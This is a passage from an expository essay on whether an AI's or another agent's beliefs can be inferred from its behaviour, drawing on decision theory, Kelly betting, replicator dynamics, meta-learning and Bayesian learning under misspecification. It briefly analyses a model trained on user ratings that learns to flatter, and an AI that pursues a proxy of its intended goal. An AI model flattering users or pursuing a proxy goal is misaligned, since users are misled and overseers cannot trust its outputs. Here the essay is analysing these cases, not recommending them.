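The observer can rule out a treatment if its best case is worse than another treatment's worst case. Suppose 90% of the familiar patients already had healthy blood pressure, and patients who both had it and recovered made up 30% of everyone on A and 80% of everyone on B. The remaining 10% could raise A's figure to at most 40%, which is below B's minimum of 80%, so the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that if no treatment can be ruled out this way, then for each treatment, some model fits the data and makes that treatment at least as good as the rest.

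Data from several environments can narrow the range, provided the AI is grounded in all of them. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, no amount of past behaviour rules anything out.

Relaxing the other assumptions widens the range. If the AI's predictions about familiar patients may be slightly wrong, the two worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than recovery. If its own measure of success counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the worst cases are no lower than −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's measure relates to recovery, both fall to −1, which gives the observer no information, and the problem of unknown values returns.

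### Perceived harm and fairness

Some of an agent's beliefs remain open even in its familiar environment. One is whether the AI thinks it harms patients by giving them B, in the sense that they would have recovered on A. It may believe that everyone who would recover on A would also recover on B, in which case B harms nobody. Or it may believe that the 40% who would recover on A are exactly the 40% for whom B fails. Both beliefs fit the recovery rates, so the AI's estimate of the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. (The general formula that Bellot and colleagues print gives this range here, but it can't be right in every case. If both treatments always worked, it would put the harm at 100% instead of zero.)

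Behaviour reveals even less about perceived fairness. Under Bellot and colleagues' definition, an AI considers a decision fair to members of a group if it believes they would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Suppose a decision turns out well for 60% of the women it affects. The AI may believe that it would have turned out well for none of these women, or for all of them, had they been men. The difference it believes in could therefore be anything from −60 to +40 percentage points. This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so an observer can never establish from behaviour either that the AI considers its decision unfair or that it considers it close to fair.

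These beliefs concern what would have happened to the same people under different conditions, which Nayebi's theorem also leaves open.

### Are "as if" beliefs beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about whether the probabilities that fit an agent's choices would be its beliefs, even if only one set fitted. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a bank machine isn't a human teller with a tireless work ethic just because we can represent it as one.

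They imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

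Equating the theorem's probabilities with beliefs therefore requires a further assumption. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this assumption is empirical, psychological evidence counts against it. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. A theory that infers beliefs and desires from choices alone can easily misdescribe these people because it leaves out fear. If the assumption is not empirical, Meacham and Weisberg think the resulting account of belief is uninteresting.

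Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek give the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences. The monk can still think that rain is likely, so having a belief can't just be a matter of having certain preferences.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, makes a different objection. If someone's preferences can be represented using probabilities, they can also be represented using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, suppose belief is measured on a scale from 1 for impossible to 10 for certain. A 70% belief in rain becomes 7.3 and a 30% belief in dry weather becomes 3.7, which add up to 11 instead of 10. With a suitably adjusted rule for combining beliefs and values, this scale gives all the same choices. So even if someone's choices fit a set of probabilities, that doesn't show that their degrees of belief are probabilities.

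An obvious response is that the two scales describe the same beliefs, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for when two representations are just different ways of saying the same thing.

*Interpretationists* hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that make sense in light of it, so behaving "as if" you have a belief is enough to have it. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this kind of view, holds that attributing beliefs is justified when it predicts behaviour well. It is useful to treat a hibernating bear as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, whatever is going on in its brain. An interpretationist can reply that if Holmes would go on protecting Adler in all circumstances, he doesn't really want to endanger her. The monk is a harder case, but an interpretationist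 can point to what he would say about the weather, or what he would do if he came to want something.

Interpretationism makes it easier for a trained network or a bacterial clone to count as having beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that only one set of beliefs fits its behaviour. The bettor who thinks rain is 70% likely and the one who thinks it is 50% likely differ by more than a choice of scale, because they would give different answers about how often to expect rain. If stakes were the only behaviour, an interpretationist would have to accept that nothing makes one description true and the other false.

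## Whether training a neural network is selection for growth

The developers of a neural network know what score training improves, while an observer of a bettor or an animal may not know the equivalent score. The growth law applies to a network only if its score has the same form as a bettor's growth, which is the logarithm of the stake on the actual outcome plus a term that is the same for everyone. Training must also favour high scores much as selection does.

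### Predicting text as Kelly betting

Developers first train a language model to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and developers score it by its log loss on the token that came next. *Gradient descent* changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce this loss.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) splits the average loss into the entropy of the text and the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the same for every model, so models differ only in relative entropy, as bettors do.

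*Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* describes a gambler who divides all his money among the possible next symbols. If there are d symbols and each dollar bet on the correct one returns d dollars, the logarithm of his money grows with each symbol by an average of ln d minus his average log loss. Suppose two language models have average losses of 2.00 and 2.01 nats per token. After 1,000 tokens, a gambler who bet according to the first would have about 22,000 times as much money as one who started with the same amount and used the second.

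Guarantees about prediction can also be converted into guarantees about money, as *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016) shows for coin tosses. One standard forecaster starts with no information about the coin, yet over T tosses its log loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability by at most ½ ln T + ln 2, which is 3.0 nats for 100 tosses. If 70 of those 100 tosses come up heads, a bettor who uses these forecasts at even money turns $1 into at least $187.

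Gradient descent on log loss moves a network towards the same stakes that selection favours. A network might have a single weight that controls q, the probability it assigns to rain. Each wet week raises the weight in proportion to 1 − q, and each dry week lowers it in proportion to q. If it rains in 70% of weeks, the two effects balance only when q is 70%.

But nothing multiplies during training, because gradient descent alters a single setting of the weights, whereas a betting pool contains many bettors at once. The loss ranks all possible settings just as growth would rank bettors, but training may never reach the best setting.

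The accurate probabilities are also probabilities of text. If 30% of writers who begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular myth, the best predictor gives the myth a probability of 30%, whether or not it has other information about the truth.

### A point for each correct guess

Suppose a network must guess "rain" or "dry" and gets one point when it is right. If the chance of rain is p and the network guesses rain with probability q, its average score is

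pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This expected score is a straight line in q, and it rises with q whenever p is above one half. The best policy is then to guess rain every time, whether p is 51% or 99%. The network is like Kelly's gambler who could not reinvest, because its points add up instead of multiplying. An observer who sees an optimal network always guess rain can infer only that rain is at least as likely as dry weather.

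In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model first by log loss and then for reward. They wrote transcripts for two characters, "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After training by log loss on equal numbers of each character's transcripts, the model spoke as each about half the time, matching the data. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a policy to increase its reward. After this, the model spoke as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

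So the earlier probability near one half reflected the frequencies in the transcripts, but the later probability near one reflected only which character earned more. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this set-up, every character whose average reward is below the maximum eventually disappears, however small the shortfall.

### Policies that look like beliefs

Developers often don't want a policy to become this predictable, so they add a bonus for randomness equal to a *temperature* τ times the policy's entropy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected reward from that action. These probabilities sum to one and change smoothly, so they look like beliefs.

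Suppose an agent gets a point for each correct guess about whether it will rain, and it guesses rain 70% of the time. If p is its belief that it will rain, the expected reward for guessing rain minus that for guessing no rain is 2p − 1. The agent's behaviour is consistent with a belief of 70% and a temperature of 0.47, 60% and 0.24, or 99% and 1.16. If the developers double the points and retrain the agent with the 70% belief at the same temperature, it will guess rain 84% of the time, although the chance of rain hasn't changed. An observer who knows both the points and the temperature can work out the 70% belief, provided training has reached the best policy.

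Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as the model before this stage of training. Fan shows that the best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a uniform reference policy, this reduces to the formula with τ.

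Fan calls this a generalised Bayes update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the probability of the evidence. But a reward need not be evidence. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a blunt one 80%, and users' ratings make the reward for flattery one point higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy flatters 65% of the time, even though the model has received no information about which answer is true. The formula describes an ordinary Bayesian update only when r/β equals the log-probability of some evidence, up to an additive constant.

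### Policy gradients and the replicator equation

Training on rewards can nevertheless follow the same equation as natural selection. Take an agent that faces one choice repeatedly. A *softmax* policy assigns each action a number, its *logit*, and chooses the action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the replicator equation for this agent as

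dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[q(a) − v],

where π(a) is the probability of action a, q(a) is its expected return and v is the policy's average return. Actions take the place of types, and returns take the place of fitness. Each logit rises at the rate q(a) − v.

The ordinary *policy gradient*, a basic method of reinforcement learning, instead changes each logit at the rate π(a)[q(a) − v]. The extra factor of π(a) makes a rare action slow to recover. Suppose there are two actions and the better one returns one unit more. Its probability rises from 1% to 50% in 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation, but takes 54 under the policy gradient. Starting from 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and about 500.

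Hennes and colleagues illustrate the ordinary gradient's disadvantage with matching pennies. The learner wins a round by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. A learner that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps ends up at most about one point behind the best fixed choice, however long the game. One that follows the ordinary gradient falls behind roughly in proportion to the square root of the game's length. If this second learner has a third option that always loses, the gap grows in proportion to the length itself.

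The *natural* policy gradient removes the extra factor because it measures the size of a step by the change in the agent's probabilities, not its logits. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action, it gives the replicator equation exactly. Hennes and colleagues adapt it to neural networks with a one-line change to the ordinary algorithm, applying the natural gradient at the network's output and the ordinary gradient to the weights behind it. The match with the replicator equation is then no longer exact, because the same weights affect the agent's actions in many situations, and a step that raises one logit can also move others.

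An agent usually sees the reward only for the action it tried. To estimate the return on an action it takes 1% of the time, it has to multiply the observed reward by 100. According to *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022), this correction cancels against the extra factor in the ordinary gradient that slows learning about rare actions, but it remains in the neural replicator method and makes that method's updates noisier.

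The two gradients also treat ties differently. Suppose a model expresses three characters with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the first two earn one point while the third earns nothing. Bayes' rule preserves the odds between hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well, and the replicator equation likewise keeps the first two characters at 2 to 1. Under the ordinary gradient, their ratio reaches about 8 to 1 by the time the third character falls to 1%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such ratios keep rising but leave open where they end. In this example, the first character's probability approaches 100%. The logits always add up to the same total, so as the third falls without limit, the first must rise without limit. An observer might then conclude that the first character had earned more than the second, when it had only started out more common.

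Even if training matched the replicator equation exactly, the policy would not be a set of beliefs about the weather, because when correct guesses earn points, the competing "hypotheses" are the guesses themselves. A policy that guesses rain 99% of the time has in effect converged on the guess that earns the most points on average, and that guess would be rain even if the chance of rain were only 51%.

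### When the hypotheses make predictions

Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) give a more general result in *Conjugate Natural Selection*. Their hypotheses can be genomes, investment portfolios, predictive models or settings of a network's weights. There may be too many hypotheses to track one by one, so a few parameters describe how probability is spread over them. For example, a bell-shaped distribution over points on a plane needs only five numbers.

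The replicator equation would usually distort the bell into a shape that the five numbers could not describe. Raab and colleagues prove that *Fisher–Rao natural gradient descent* stays as close to the replicator equation as the chosen family of shapes allows. At each instant, it minimises the average squared error in the hypotheses' relative growth rates.

A journey from Rome to Chicago illustrates the natural gradient. The cities have almost the same latitude, so someone who treats latitude and longitude as a flat grid will set off nearly due west, but the shortest route over the globe starts towards the north-west. Ordinary gradient descent treats a network's parameters like the flat grid, while the natural gradient accounts for how each change in the parameters alters the network's probability distribution.

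If each hypothesis is a predictive model and its loss is log loss, the replicator equation becomes Bayes' rule in continuous time. The natural gradient is then the best available approximation to Bayesian updating, but it may still be a poor one. For example, if two very different hypotheses fit the data equally well, a single bell curve must either favour one of them or give a lot of probability to hypotheses in between.

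| Process | "Hypothesis" | Its weight | What raises the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting pool | A bettor's fixed stakes | Share of the money | A large stake on the actual outcome |
| Natural policy gradient, one choice | An action | Probability of choosing it | Above-average reward |
| Mixture of characters | A whole policy | Probability of expressing it | Above-average reward |
| Fisher–Rao gradient on log loss | A predictive model | Probability in the distribution over models | Giving the observation a high probability |

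Standard training fits none of these rows exactly. It keeps a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution over settings, and it rarely uses the exact natural gradient, which for a network with a billion weights would involve inverting a billion-by-billion matrix.

### Training on many tasks

A network that has learned only that a certain coin lands heads 70% of the time has an accurate belief but doesn't update it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can also produce updating. For each training sequence, the developers choose a task at random, such as a coin with a particular bias, without telling the network which one. They reset the network's memory and score its predictions by log loss throughout the sequence.

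Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin with an 80% chance of heads and half from one with a 40% chance. Two-thirds of the sequences that start with heads come from the first coin, so a network gets the lowest loss on their next toss by predicting heads with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 67%. After an initial tails, the best prediction is 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, which are also the prices that Ann's and Ben's betting pool would reach after a wet or a dry first week. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because the training sequences already come from each coin in the right proportion.

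The general argument again uses the penalty from the growth law. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network's average excess loss on whole sequences is the relative entropy between the mixture of all the tasks and the network's probabilities. This excess is zero only if the network predicts like a Bayesian whose prior is the frequency of each task in training. If every bias is equally common, the best predictions follow the same rule as the stakes of the bettor who started with no opinion about rain and learned from each week's weather.

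For a trained network to make Bayesian predictions, its memory must start in the same state for every sequence and have room for whatever matters about the past, such as the counts of heads and tails. Some setting of the weights must produce those predictions, and training must use enough sequences and come close to the lowest possible loss. The new sequence must also come from one of the tasks in the mixture. Ortega and colleagues note that even then, the network's behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how it generalises.

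Genewein and colleagues regard large language models as implicitly trained this way, since their text comes from many sources. They accept that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs could keep such models from behaving as Bayesians, but they expect better models to come closer. This expectation is reasonable for text like the training text, but the theorem guarantees nothing for other kinds of text. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found departures from Bayes' rule on such unfamiliar text.

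The training mixture also limits what examples can teach. An ideal predictor trained on coins of every bias can learn from a run of tosses that a coin lands heads about 20% of the time. But no run of tosses can teach it that the coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80% and nothing in between, because its posterior always has a single peak. According to Genewein and colleagues, developers would have to change the weights to teach it that.

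Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bound how far a network trained on finite data falls short. They score numerical predictions by squared error, and split the total error into two parts. The *posterior variance* is the error that even a perfect Bayesian would make because the examples leave the task uncertain. The *Bayes gap* is the network's additional error. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the part of the gap due to limited training data is at most

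m/(pN) + 1/N

for a network with m internal features and N training prompts of p examples each. Lengthening the prompts reduces only m/(pN), so the network also needs to see many different tasks. More features let it imitate the Bayesian predictor more closely but require more data.

The title is broader than the theorem, which covers a simplified network that averages its examples and ignores their order, not an ordinary language model. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the data. Squared error rewards a network only for predicting the correct average. A network that is certain of 5 and one that gives 0 and 10 equal probability would both predict 5, so an observer could not tell them apart.

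These results also don't determine the mechanism. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes two theoretical traditions. One treats a trained network as an approximation to Bayes' rule, and the other treats it as running an algorithm, such as least squares, on the examples. The two can agree, because some simple algorithms give exactly the Bayesian answer for a suitable prior.

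The theory also extends to agents that act. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that learns to predict what an expert who knows the task would do. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that the expert would pull the left lever, an agent trained with log loss learns to pull it 70% of the time. This policy, known as *Thompson sampling*, reveals a probability, but it is optimal for predicting the expert, not for earning reward. If only one pull remains, exactly one lever wins and the prizes are equal, an agent trained to maximise reward would always pull the left lever.

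The acting agent must also avoid treating its own choices as evidence. If an expert pulls the left lever, that suggests the lever is good, but an agent that pulls it at random can learn about the lever only from the result.

### Competition among weight settings

Bayes' rule can also describe training, with each setting of the weights as a hypothesis. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a case where this description is exact. In this case, each training step uses all the data, pulls every weight slightly towards zero and adds random noise. If the steps are tiny and training runs long enough, the probability that the network has a given setting of the weights equals that setting's posterior probability.

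The developers set this Bayesian's prior through the pull towards zero. They also set how noisy it takes the data to be, because the temperature T of the added noise fixes the assumed variance at T/2. The data may be much noisier or much cleaner than this. A single run also yields only one draw from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian would average the predictions of all the settings.

Other work uses Bayesian theory to predict which solutions training finds first. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a network to a data compressor, which must describe both a rule and the data that the rule fails to predict. Suppose a simple shortcut labels 90% of images correctly and a more complex rule labels 99% correctly. With well-calibrated probabilities, the complex rule saves about 0.39 bits per image. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe,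 it is worth using only after about 2,600 images. The extra 1,000 bits correspond to a prior probability 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower, just as a bettor might start with almost no money. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend this kind of theory to rewards. In their idealised learner, the posterior weight of a policy falls exponentially with its regret. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of weight settings with the lowest value of roughly

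nG + λ ln n,

where G is the regret of the best policy in the region and λ measures its complexity. A policy has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well, which gives it a large share of the prior. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 2, while a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 10. The learner favours the simple policy for about the first 650 episodes, even though it performs worse.

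They tested the prediction on an agent looking for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head reliably for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated complexity rose.

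The agent in this experiment learned by ordinary policy gradients, and the link between policy gradients and Bayesian updating remains a conjecture. A learner could pick up easy behaviours before hard ones for reasons unrelated to a posterior. The idealised learner updates its posterior on regret, so even if the conjecture is right, training selects policies that earn reward. It selects for accurate beliefs only where the reward depends on them.

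## What happens when the environment changes or no hypothesis is true

The growth law ranks bettors by their distance from fixed probabilities. If those probabilities change, a bettor who never learns keeps betting the wrong stakes. A bettor who learns can adjust, at a speed that depends on what she thought possible at the start. Some learners who do very well in a stable environment do disastrously after a single change.

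### Learners competing in one market

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares learners in a market that works like the betting pool. In each round one of several states of the world occurs, with fixed probabilities that do not depend on earlier rounds. Traders divide their wealth among assets that each pay out in only one state. (Ordinary shares pay out in many states, but traders can combine them to get a payout in only one if the market offers enough different shares.) No trader tries to influence prices. A trader *survives* if their share of the wealth stays above some positive level, and *vanishes* if it tends to zero.

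Whether a trader survives depends on their regret, defined here as the logarithm of what the best fixed stakes, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus the logarithm of what the trader actually earned. If two traders start with equal wealth, the logarithm of the ratio between their fortunes always equals the difference between their regrets. So a trader survives if and only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant.

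This standard is stricter than *no-regret*, the term computer scientists use for a learning algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero. For bets of this kind, the best general-purpose algorithms keep their total regret after T rounds below some multiple of ln T, whatever the outcomes, but ln T grows without limit. A no-regret trader can therefore come arbitrarily close to the ideal growth rate while its share of wealth tends to zero against a rival whose regret stays bounded. Even if two traders' regrets both grow like ln T, the share of the one with the larger multiple tends to zero.

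Nobody can avoid regret entirely without foresight. A trader who knows that the chance of rain is 70% will still wish they had staked 75% on rain if it rains in 75 weeks out of 100. Easley and colleagues show that the average regret of a trader who knows the true probabilities approaches (S − 1)/2 nats when there are S possible outcomes, or half a nat when there are two.

A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, does nearly as well as a trader who knows the truth. If she starts with ten equally likely hypotheses, her bets are the same as if she had split her starting wealth equally among ten traders, each betting on a different hypothesis. One of those traders is right, so she always has at least a tenth as much as an informed trader who began with the same amount. She survives and drives out every learner whose regret keeps growing.

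### Priors that are too wide or omit the truth

A Bayesian who starts with every chance of rain equally likely does not survive against these rivals, because no single hypothesis gets a positive share of her money. Her regret after T rounds grows like ½ ln T. If the true chance is 70%, a bettor who knows this typically has 9 times her wealth after 100 rounds, 87 times after 10,000 and 870 times after a million.

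Easley and colleagues point out that betting in this way is also a standard no-regret algorithm. The outcome therefore depends on whether the learner initially gave the exact truth positive probability, rather than on whether the learner is Bayesian.

If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses omits the truth, she settles on the closest one and then falls behind any no-regret learner at a constant rate, so her share of resources shrinks towards zero. This can take a long time. Suppose the true chance is 70% and she has settled on 71%. The relative entropy, which is the average rate at which she falls behind, is only 0.00024 per round. If she and a Bayesian with a wide prior start with equal resources, she typically stays ahead for about 20,000 rounds.

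Easley and colleagues estimate that a Bayesian whose best hypothesis is off by ε can keep up with a rival whose regret is constant for a time of order 1/ε². If the rival's regret grows like ln T, their upper limit is of order 1/ε³. This second limit is generous, at a million rounds for an error of one percentage point.

They also simulated a million rounds in which one state had a 70% chance of occurring. The Bayesian considered probabilities of 80%, 90% and 30% for that state. Her rival chose among 70%, 90% and 30%, using a no-regret algorithm that favours options with good records but keeps trying the others. During the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, but in the second half of the run her rival held almost all of it almost all the time. The rival had an advantage because only its options included the true probability. When both learners had the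 same three options, including the true one, the Bayesian won.

In another simulation, two Bayesians coexisted because both considered the true hypothesis, one among three hypotheses and the other among four. Their priors still affected their shares of the wealth. The first began with a third of her money on the truth and the second with a quarter, so their wealth should end up in a ratio of about 4 to 3.

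Small random errors in updating can stop a learner from settling on the truth even when it is among her hypotheses. Suppose that in each round she gives the new evidence slightly too much weight and her previous opinion slightly too little, or the reverse, with equal chances. The errors average zero, but their effects don't cancel. If they are 10%, one error of each kind multiplies her old log odds by 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99, so old evidence gradually fades. Easley and colleagues prove that her beliefs never converge and that her regret grows in proportion to time.

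They don't calculate how fast it grows, and the growth may be extremely slow when errors are small. With 1% errors, an observation typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. A learner who can still use most of the evidence from the last 14,000 rounds will very rarely confuse 70% with 30%.

### Doing better than Bayes' rule

When no hypothesis is true, a learner can sometimes do better by departing from Bayes' rule. If the true probability is 70%, a single Bayesian with the three wrong bettors' hypotheses (60%, 50% and 90%) ends up forecasting 60%, as their market did.

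Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, consider a learner who moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The fraction γ shrinks with the number of observations n, for example as 1/n. The learner's forecasts then provably converge to the best weighted average of the hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the best single hypothesis. With the three hypotheses above, the conservative learner's forecast converges to 70%, which is not one of the three.

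A betting pool follows the same formula if everyone stakes a fraction γ of their money each week and keeps the rest. When the stakes are small, a bettor's wealth depends on their average return. At a price of 70%, every bettor's average return is zero, so nobody gains on anybody else and the price doesn't change. When bettors stake all their money, the growth of the logarithm of wealth determines who wins, and fluctuations reduce that growth. They reduce it least for the 60% bettor, who eventually ends up with all the money.

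By the growth law, the conservative learner would eventually take almost all the money from a Bayesian with the same hypotheses. In *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), Massari and Newton also found that other rules can earn higher payoffs than Bayes' rule.

But learning slowly is not enough in itself. Bervoets and colleagues show that a learner who raises the probability of each observation to a fixed power below one before applying Bayes' rule also reacts less to evidence, yet still ends up with the best single hypothesis. And a learner can forecast the evidence well while remaining unsure which state produces it. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two states she is in and thinks her signal is right 90% of the time, when it is right two-thirds of the time. A Bayesian becomes certain of the correct state, while the conservative learner's confidence in it stops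 at 17/24, or about 71%.

If a learner's actions affect what she observes, her beliefs may cycle without ever settling. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits Nyarko with first identifying such cycles. For example, a shopkeeper might have two wrong models of demand. The best price is high under one model and low under the other, but each model fits the sales figures worse than the other does when she charges the price that is best under it. Whichever model she adopts, she will eventually see sales that lead her to switch to the other, even though her customers never change.

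### A single reversal

Shalizi's theorem requires each hypothesis's average performance to converge. It may not converge if the environment keeps changing, and even one change can ruin a Bayesian agent.

Suppose she begins by thinking that the chance of rain each week is either 70% or 30%, and that the two are equally likely. Each wet week multiplies her odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each dry week divides them by 7/3. After 100 weeks, 70 of them wet, her log odds are 40 × ln(7/3), or about 34, which corresponds to odds of about 500 trillion to one.

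Now the chance of rain drops to 30%. Her log odds fall by an average of 0.34 a week, so she needs about 100 weeks to get back to even odds, and for most of that time she stakes almost exactly 70% on rain. If the first period had lasted 10,000 weeks, she would need about 10,000 more to get back to even odds. Easley and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that a single change can make a Bayesian's regret grow in proportion to the length of the run, even when both the old and the new probabilities are on her list. They measure regret against a bettor who knows the probabilities in each period.

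She has made no mistake in applying Bayes' rule. Her mistake was to assume that whichever hypothesis was true would stay true.

Suppose instead that the two hypotheses are genotypes, and that 1% of each type's offspring mutate into the other. The first type can then make up at most 99% of the population after mutation, so its odds never exceed 99 to 1, or 4.6 in log odds. If the log odds fall by 0.34 a week after the reversal, the population returns to even odds in about 14 weeks, whether the stable period lasted 100 weeks or 10,000.

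### Mutation as an expectation of change

The mutating population is doing a different Bayesian calculation. A *hidden Markov model* describes a state that nobody can observe directly, but that affects what people do observe and changes from round to round with fixed probabilities. Here the hidden state is whether the chance of rain is currently 70% or 30%. A statistician tracking it would apply Bayes' rule to each week's weather, then adjust her probabilities to allow for a possible change of state.

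*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection followed by mutation is the same calculation as the statistician's, with mutation rates in place of the probabilities of change. The proportions of types just after selection match her estimate of the current state, which engineers call the *filtering* estimate, and the proportions just after mutation match her forecast of next week's state.

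*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* extends the result to continuous traits and continuous time. In its model, each trait value corresponds to a predicted measurement, and fitness falls with the square of the difference between that prediction and a noisy observation. As the interval between observations shrinks, the distribution of traits approaches the Bayesian posterior for the hidden quantity behind the observations.

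The same paper also considers a population whose mutations follow the wrong dynamics because the hidden quantity drifts at an unknown constant rate. In a simple linear case, many combinations of selection strength and reward for conformity minimise the long-run error, but only one also makes the population's spread an accurate measure of that error.

Iacovacci thinks mutation breaks the match with Bayes' rule and proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment, in which the mutant offspring is the treated case, its parent is the control, and selection keeps mutations that do no harm. Mutation does break the match if "Bayesian" means learning about something fixed. But Iacovacci also splits the dynamics into a Bayesian step and a mutation step, so nobody disputes the mathematics. Akyıldız accepts a related limit. Filters of this kind usually forget the past exponentially fast, so he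 thinks evolution with mutation is closer to tracking than to learning.

A steady supply of badly adapted mutants matches correct updating by someone who expects the odds to reverse about once in 100 weeks, even though it looks wasteful while the environment is stable. This match doesn't show that real mutation rates are well suited to the environment. They would be only if mutation produced the types that suit the next environment about as often as the environment changes, and the equations don't guarantee this.

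Computer scientists found the same rule while looking for ways to combine forecasts. Herbster and Warmuth's *Fixed Share* algorithm updates each expert's weight by Bayes' rule, then takes a fixed fraction of all the weight and redistributes it equally among the experts. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that this too is inference in a hidden Markov model. A fraction of zero gives ordinary Bayes, and a fraction of one discards everything the algorithm has learned. Mutation at 1% between two types is Fixed Share with a fraction of 2%, because half of the redistributed weight returns to the type it came from.

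*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) gives a bound that can be used to calculate how much this protection helps. An algorithm's log loss exceeds that of any sequence of experts by at most −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the algorithm assigned to that sequence in advance. Over 200 weeks with a reversal in the middle, a bettor who uses the 1% rule therefore loses at most 7.3 nats relative to someone who knew both probabilities and the date of the change, while the ordinary Bayesian loses 34.

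### Two hybrids

In a stable environment, expecting change under the 1% rule can cost a bettor up to about 1% of her wealth in every round, so her regret may keep growing. Easley and colleagues propose a Bayesian who expects change less and less. After her tth update, she adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

A little algebra shows that this is Fixed Share with a shrinking fraction. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* explains why the rate of shrinkage matters. If the fraction falls like 1/t, the fractions add up to infinity, and the learner is in effect certain that there will always be another change. That expectation keeps adding to her loss even if the environment is stable. If the fractions have a finite sum, as they do with 1/t², she gives some probability to there being no more changes, and the total loss from expecting changes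 stays bounded.

After 100 weeks, this bettor's log odds cannot exceed about 9.2, so she recovers from a reversal in about 27 weeks. After 10,000 weeks, she needs about 54 weeks to recover. Easley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, her regret stays bounded if the probabilities never change and is of order n ln T if there are n periods with different probabilities. Both guarantees require her list to include the true probabilities for every period.

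The table compares what $1 becomes after 200 weeks of betting at even money. In the stable case, it rains in 140 of the 200 weeks. In the other case, it rains in 70 of the first 100 weeks and 30 of the second 100.

| Bettor | Stable at 70% | Reversal after week 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stakes 70% on rain | $14 million | 3 millionths of a cent |
| Bayesian comparing 70% and 30% | $7 million | 3 millionths of a cent |
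| The same, adding 1/t² to each weight | More than $2 million | More than $250 |
| The same, with 1% mutation | More than $900,000 | More than $9,000 |
| Bayesian who starts with every chance equally likely | $1.1 million | 9 cents |
| Always stakes 50% on rain | $1 | $1 |

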